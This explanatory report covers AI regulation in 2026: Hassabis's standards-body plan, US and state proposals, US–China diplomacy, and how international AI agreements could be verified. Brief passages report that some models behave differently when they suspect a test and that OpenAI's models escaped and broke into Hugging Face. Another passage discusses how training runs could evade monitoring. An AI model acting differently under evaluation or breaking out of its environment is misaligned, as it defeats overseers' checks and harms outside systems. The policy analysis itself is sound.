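Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Most start-ups and open-source developers do not, so critics fear safety rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and give open-source developers seats on the board. He also told Axios that companies would see the label "frontier" as prestigious. The label may appeal to a company looking for investors, but the company would still have to pay for a compliance department.

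The harder case is an open-weight model that does reach the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best American models. Under the plan, it would take the same tests as a closed model, but the fourth step, fixing vulnerabilities after release, works only if the developer can still change the model people use. A standard that relied on later repairs would therefore be too lax for open models, while one strict enough for them would be stricter than closed models need. Hassabis would have to accept different standards for the two, which open-source developers would probably see as unfair, or treat them alike and accept more risk from open models.

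### What Washington did

The Trump administration was already regulating frontier models when Hassabis published his essay, though not in an orderly way. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to voluntarily let the government see powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

Later that month, the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It may have disabled them for everyone because an online service cannot easily tell citizens from foreigners. According to Axios, Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Claims Journal reports that both companies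 considered the government's response excessive for the safety problems it had found.

The government could therefore already stop a model using a law meant for exports, but nobody had said in advance what standards a model had to meet. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It made his plan more attractive to companies that would normally resist regulation, because they had learned that the alternative might be a sudden order.

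He had also briefed the administration, other lab leaders and European officials for months beforehand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent". Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of such rules, preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. This broad support made the plan more feasible, but the worry about capture remains because many of those who praised it run companies that the body would regulate.

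Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. According to the article, as republished by Claims Journal, an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but Trump had not yet seen it. The article did not specify who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

The proposal got as far as a draft executive order. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a text calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the companies behind the most advanced models, but that the effort had stalled. Divisions within the administration may partly explain why. Axios had reported in July that the administration publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI" while officials privately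 admitted that they could not leave the labs entirely alone.

The voluntary review went ahead instead. Officials finished its framework on August 1 but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. Their complaint resembles critics' fear of capture under Hassabis's plan, though here a government programme gave the large companies the advantage. The board he proposed would have had open-source members, so smaller developers could at least have seen the rules.

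On September 29, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with no penalties and no requirement to publish audit results. The accord resembles the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan, without promising a compulsory stage to follow. Breaking it might damage a company's reputation, but outsiders who could not read the audits would have trouble detecting a breach.

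PYMNTS reports that bank regulators began acting on the cyber risks of frontier AI months before the accord, and that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The ECB did not have to wait for an AI law, because banks already had a general duty to manage their risks. It relied on the kind of existing sector rules that Hassabis supported at Stanford, and its speed counts against his view that regulation is always too slow.

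### Does the Standards Body exist?

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body working "before year-end". With less than four weeks left in the year, the body almost certainly did not exist. The draft order had stalled, the September accord had left enforcement to the companies, and members of Congress were still proposing to create a regulator.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but their other provisions differ.

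| Proposal | What sets it apart | Nearest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Hassabis's preference for light rules |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Amodei's agency |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Hassabis's coordinated slowdown |

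All three are closer to Amodei's plan than to Hassabis's on the main point of disagreement, because they give the government, rather than an industry-funded body, the power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act would also address accidents that pre-release tests miss, since evaluators inside a company could monitor its unreleased models.

None of the proposals is law. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, six months after the date by which Hassabis feared that open models could have dangerous cyber and biological abilities.

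States have moved faster than Congress. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Such audits are part of what Bengio asked for. The three federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all prefer one national system to a patchwork of state rules.

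### Is wrong regulation worse than none?

In October, Hassabis appeared to turn against regulation. 程 quotes him in Chinese as saying that it is completely wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, because they will almost inevitably get the rules wrong. The quotation ends "错误的监管比缺乏监管危害更大" (roughly, "wrong regulation does more harm than a lack of regulation").

He presumably said this in English, so the Chinese wording may be stronger or weaker than his own. The article discusses his *Wall Street Journal* interview that month, but it also covers ideas he had put forward as early as February, and it doesn't date or source this remark. The remark is therefore poor evidence that he changed his mind in October.

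Taken literally, the idea that nobody should regulate what people do not fully understand contradicts his plan. In July he wrote that action was urgent because progress was outpacing understanding. Under that rule, the Standards Body could not make its tests compulsory until the science had settled, yet he expects AGI within two to three years.

Hassabis may have meant only that legislators should not write detailed technical requirements into law. This narrower reading fits better with his Stanford talk, where he followed his objection to outdated rules with a request for ones that could adapt. His plan avoids writing such requirements into law by starting with voluntary tests and making them compulsory only once they work.

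Even so, the comparison with having no rules at all is too strong. Bad regulation can do serious harm, for example if a useless test makes people trust a dangerous model or if costly rules delay a cure. But governments can reverse a bad rule, which they can't do with a pandemic. If a mistaken test holds back a safe model for 30 days, the loss is usually small compared with the harm Hassabis fears.

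His other remarks that autumn don't suggest he had given up on regulation. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported on October 14 that he wanted to balance regulating AI with seizing its opportunities. On December 1 he publicly supported the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called the regulation and governance of AI very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

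## Could countries coordinate in time?

According to The Stanford Daily, Hassabis argued at Stanford for more international coordination on AI regulation within the next five to ten years. His July essay described how that might begin, with the United States setting up the Standards Body, which he called "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards". He hoped other countries would then agree on how to manage the most serious risks and give everyone access to the benefits.

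The newspaper's window of five to ten years from the talk runs from 2031 to 2036. At the same event, Hassabis expected AGI in about 2030, and by October he expected it by autumn 2029 at the latest. If the newspaper's window and the October forecast are both right, countries would start to coordinate at least a year and a half after AGI arrived. The newspaper's wording also allows a more favorable reading, in which coordination grows throughout the five to ten years after the talk. Hassabis wanted the Standards Body working by the end of 2026, so he was not telling governments to wait. But agreements on dangerous technology have usually taken longer than he thinks the world has, as did both of the precedents the newspaper says he used.

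### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after that test. Under the treaty, five states that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

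Inspectors can check that promise because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and raising that to about 90% takes a large plant full of centrifuges. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

The inspectors work much like auditors. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should end with 520 kg. If they find only 510 kg, the missing 10 kg is enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, so the IAEA also uses cameras and seals.

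President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances are part of the reason the number is so low, and inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have sometimes failed. Iraq was able to hide a weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War because inspectors mostly visited the sites it had declared. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that plutonium samples contradicted the government's declaration, but the country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

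*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that states accepted foreign inspectors because they strongly shared the belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or more. Many AI researchers hold a comparable view of AI, but few governments act as if they share it.

### Ozone and climate

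Hassabis has used climate change as an example of failure, which makes it an odd precedent for a call to coordinate. In February 2025 he told Axios that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that this "seems to be very difficult for the world to do", then pointed to climate as an example.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 came 23 years after the first UN climate treaty. Each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress, and nobody can punish a country that misses its target. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Global emissions were higher in 2024 than when countries signed the agreement.

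The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, went much better. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Countries signed the protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer members ten extra years to comply and later set up a fund to pay their costs.

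Members can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds everyone without each parliament having to ratify a new treaty. Hassabis should like this feature, because international law rarely gets closer to being "fleet-footed".

AI resembles both CFCs and fossil fuels. A few companies make the chips, as a few made CFCs, but nearly every country wants more AI and nobody has a substitute for it, which makes it more like fossil fuels. Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to notice than cheating on the CFC ban, because a secret training run doesn't release a gas that anyone can measure. In 2018, scientists found from air measurements that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

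### What could inspectors count?

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the secretary-general's scientific advisers, reports that Taiwan's TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

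Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too, but that still leaves roughly a million unaccounted for.

Large data centres are easy to see. One with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is normal for a building of its size. One satellite classifier detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could look like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A government that tried to hide its chips might conceal 10,000, or possibly far more.

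In training, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform about 10^25 in a month. A hidden data centre of that size would reach the European Union's threshold for systemic risk in a month and the higher threshold in Biden's revoked executive order in ten months.

Better algorithms make large training runs harder to detect every year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take 12,500 in two years and about 4,400 in three, few enough that satellites could easily miss the run. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that developers may also learn to spread one run across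 many small sites.

Governments could respond by lowering the agreement's threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more buildings. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already differ by a factor of a thousand in the largest training run they would allow, and one would require monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. Governments could instead restrict research on better algorithms. This would be the most intrusive option because research happens in people's heads and on ordinary laptops. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check compliance with such limits and concedes that studying these methods could also help people evade them.

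The audit cannot detect a copied model, because the original stays where it was and the inventory still balances, whereas stolen plutonium leaves the plant with less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. An agreement that counted chips could therefore slow the creation of new models but do little about the spread of old ones. Hassabis stressed that danger when he spoke of open models beyond any government's control.

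Inspectors could also test the models themselves. They would need to be sure the developer hadn't handed over a weaker model than the one it used, and they would need a secure computer that ran only programs both sides had approved, so that neither could steal the other's secrets. Chip makers already sell hardware with some of these features. The tests are the bigger obstacle, because MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an update to Scher and Thiergart's work, finds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Some models also behave differently when they suspect a test, a problem that inspectors weighing plutonium don't have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

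### How ready are the tools?

Researchers have proposed many ways to check what a known data centre is doing. The table lists the main ones, with estimates from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Possible now, if the host allows access |
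| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden chips and false declarations | Nearly ready, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Power meters | Whether chips are training a model | Usable for rough checks; needs work against deliberate evasion |
| Repeating part of a declared job | Whether the operator's log is true | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | What data the chips exchange | One design could be ready to fit in under two years |
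| A meter built into new chips | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread |

Power monitoring has made the most visible progress. During training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this pattern in a data centre whose operator claims only to be running finished models. It caught most disguised training runs within a day. Runs using the best disguise still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but they needed 93% more computing, so a 100-day training run would take 193 days on the same chips. This makes cheating harder, as long as inspectors know where the data centre is.

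Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods at once, because a cheat would have to defeat them all. They describe six largely independent layers, three technical and three human. If each had only an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a government that could silence its engineers and block foreign spies might disable all three human layers together, which would raise the chance of missing a violation to about 12%. Nobody has fully built the remaining technical layers or tested them against a determined state.

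Estimates of the time needed vary widely. Harack and colleagues found in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Ansari is more pessimistic and finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. If chip makers had started on built-in meters when he published in April 2026, the meters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. That range falls within the newspaper's window for coordination, but after all but the latest of the dates Hassabis has given this year for AGI.

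Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, because all of this is easier while a few companies make the chips. US export controls have kept the best chips from China since 2022, which gives Beijing a strong reason to build its own industry. The controls may therefore make an agreement harder to verify later, even if they slow Chinese AI now.

### How far would a US rule reach?

Hassabis's plan could affect foreign developers without a treaty. Once its tests became compulsory for the US market, they would cover frontier models from any country. Kahn compares this to drug regulation. A foreign company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell drugs in the US, and regulators in many other countries rely heavily on the FDA's decisions. If the AI tests were strict enough, they might become the world's standard in the same way.

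This works only if a company values the market. A Chinese developer that earned $200 million a year from American customers would probably pay $10 million to pass a test, but one that earned $2 million would leave. Chinese companies also have a huge market at home, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models. A developer that publishes its model's weights may not sell anything in the United States. Washington could stop American firms from hosting such a model, but anyone could still download it from a server abroad.

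Bank regulation is a better precedent than nuclear weapons or climate for the route Hassabis has in mind. In January 1987, American and British regulators jointly proposed a minimum amount of capital for banks. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so other governments had reason to join. Eighteen months later, the central banks of the leading industrial countries endorsed the Basel Accord. It was never a treaty, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its rules. An AI standard that spread this quickly could arrive before 2030. But the United States and Britain were allies who controlled the most important financial markets, while the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, are rivals.

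A market rule would also miss models that nobody intends to sell. As Kahn notes, a country could build a powerful model purely for military or government use, outside the system, and it could still endanger people everywhere. The United States could do this too, since Hassabis's essay sets no limits on what its government may build for itself. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Drug regulation doesn't face this problem on the same scale, because armies rarely gain a decisive advantage from an unapproved medicine. Only an agreement between governments could cover these models, and each government would have to let outsiders look at some of its most secret projects.

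### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have talked about AI safety since November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Later summits covered more subjects and focused less on danger. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Both joined a declaration in New Delhi a year later, but it was voluntary and mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits.

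In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly dialogue among governments, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither has the power to carry out inspections or make binding rules. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

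In July 2025 China proposed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, Kahn reports, Xi Jinping told a conference there that countries should develop AI through global collaboration instead of letting one country dominate, and he offered Chinese technology and training to developing nations. Access to AI is attractive to countries that have little of it. Offering it does not create a safety regime, but a safety regime might need to make a similar offer to win their support.

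Contact between the US and Chinese governments became more frequent during the year. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May to start new talks on AI safety. Their negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

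CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese government's text, quoted alongside the U.S. one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical, and neither includes limits, inspections or shared tests.

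The incident channel may still be useful. If an American model escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation, as the telephone and teleprinter links of the Cold War were meant to.

The US and Chinese governments promised another round of talks by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi said the technology must remain under human control. Hassabis had wanted the United States to lead on international standards, but six months after his talk, its president had rejected global regulation.

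### What China is doing at home

Xi's position is also reflected in Chinese policy. In September, China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers both loss of control and malicious use. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that worry American researchers. In early November, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

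The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further that month with *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read Qiushi for guidance on what they may say and do, though an essay there is not a policy.

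Chinese officials don't all accept the American version of the danger. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing dismissed September's warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering" and worries more that people will use AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear might cooperate against criminals and runaway AI agents but refuse any rule that limited its own surveillance or censorship.

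On October 16, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and offers simpler licences for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would give Beijing a legal way to keep a dangerous model in the country, which any agreement would need. But they are lightest on open models, which nobody can recall after release.

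### Who would gain from an agreement?

American supporters of talks base their case on U.S. interests rather than goodwill. The former officials Chow interviewed think the dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. An agreement could also protect Americans from Chinese models that neither government controls. The main objection is that the United States, which is ahead by about seven months on the estimate Finke uses, would have to give up its lead in exchange for promises it might not be able to verify.

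Critics in China and elsewhere suspect instead that coordination would make the American lead permanent. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching US labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Nuclear history gives the critics' suspicion some support. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty let five countries keep the weapons it denied to everyone else, and those five still have them.

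These objections can't both be right about the same rule. If all countries agreed to cap the capability of AI models, American labs would reach the cap first and wait. If nothing else changed, Chinese labs would catch up about seven months later, and the United States would lose its lead. A rule that let current leaders continue but required newcomers to get a licence, or that rationed chips according to what each country already had, would do what the critics fear. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on who may catch up and how far, as well as how fast anyone may advance.

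For most countries, the larger worry is having no say. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026) that representatives of developing countries fear a new technological dependence. Some African governments already feel pressure to join the AI race while they are still building power grids and internet connections. He thinks a slower race would give them time, provided the United States and China agree on it first.

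A standards body under US federal oversight would do little to reassure foreign governments. They would have no vote on its tests, and in June Washington cut off their citizens from Anthropic's best models without warning. Hassabis's essay doesn't mention seats on the board for other countries. The Montreal Protocol suggests it might help to give every member a vote and give poorer countries extra time and money to comply. The United States could keep the power to test models for its own market while an international group wrote the shared tests.

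### What could start before AGI?

Miailhe would begin by having the United States and China agree on what counts as an incident, who must report it and how to respond. They would then invite other countries to join. This needs no new chips, and the two countries could use the September channel to do it. Scher and Thiergart also stress that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in.

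A larger agreement would need terms for ending it and for leaving it. Finke surveyed eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified when its work would be done and the restrictions would end. For AI, he recommends a fixed-term limit, during which a new organisation would work out what developers must show before the limit rises. Countries could withdraw in an emergency after four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest-built large data centre so far took about four months, so the remaining members would have time to respond if a rival outside the agreement started to catch up.

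Governments can move much faster after a shock. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the UN Security Council took 17 days to order every country to act against the financing of terrorism. A serious AI accident might have the same effect, but anyone who believes there is little margin for error can't rely on one happening first. Without such a shock, incident reports, shared tests and visits to declared data centres could realistically begin by 2029, but reliable checks against a government determined to cheat probably could not.
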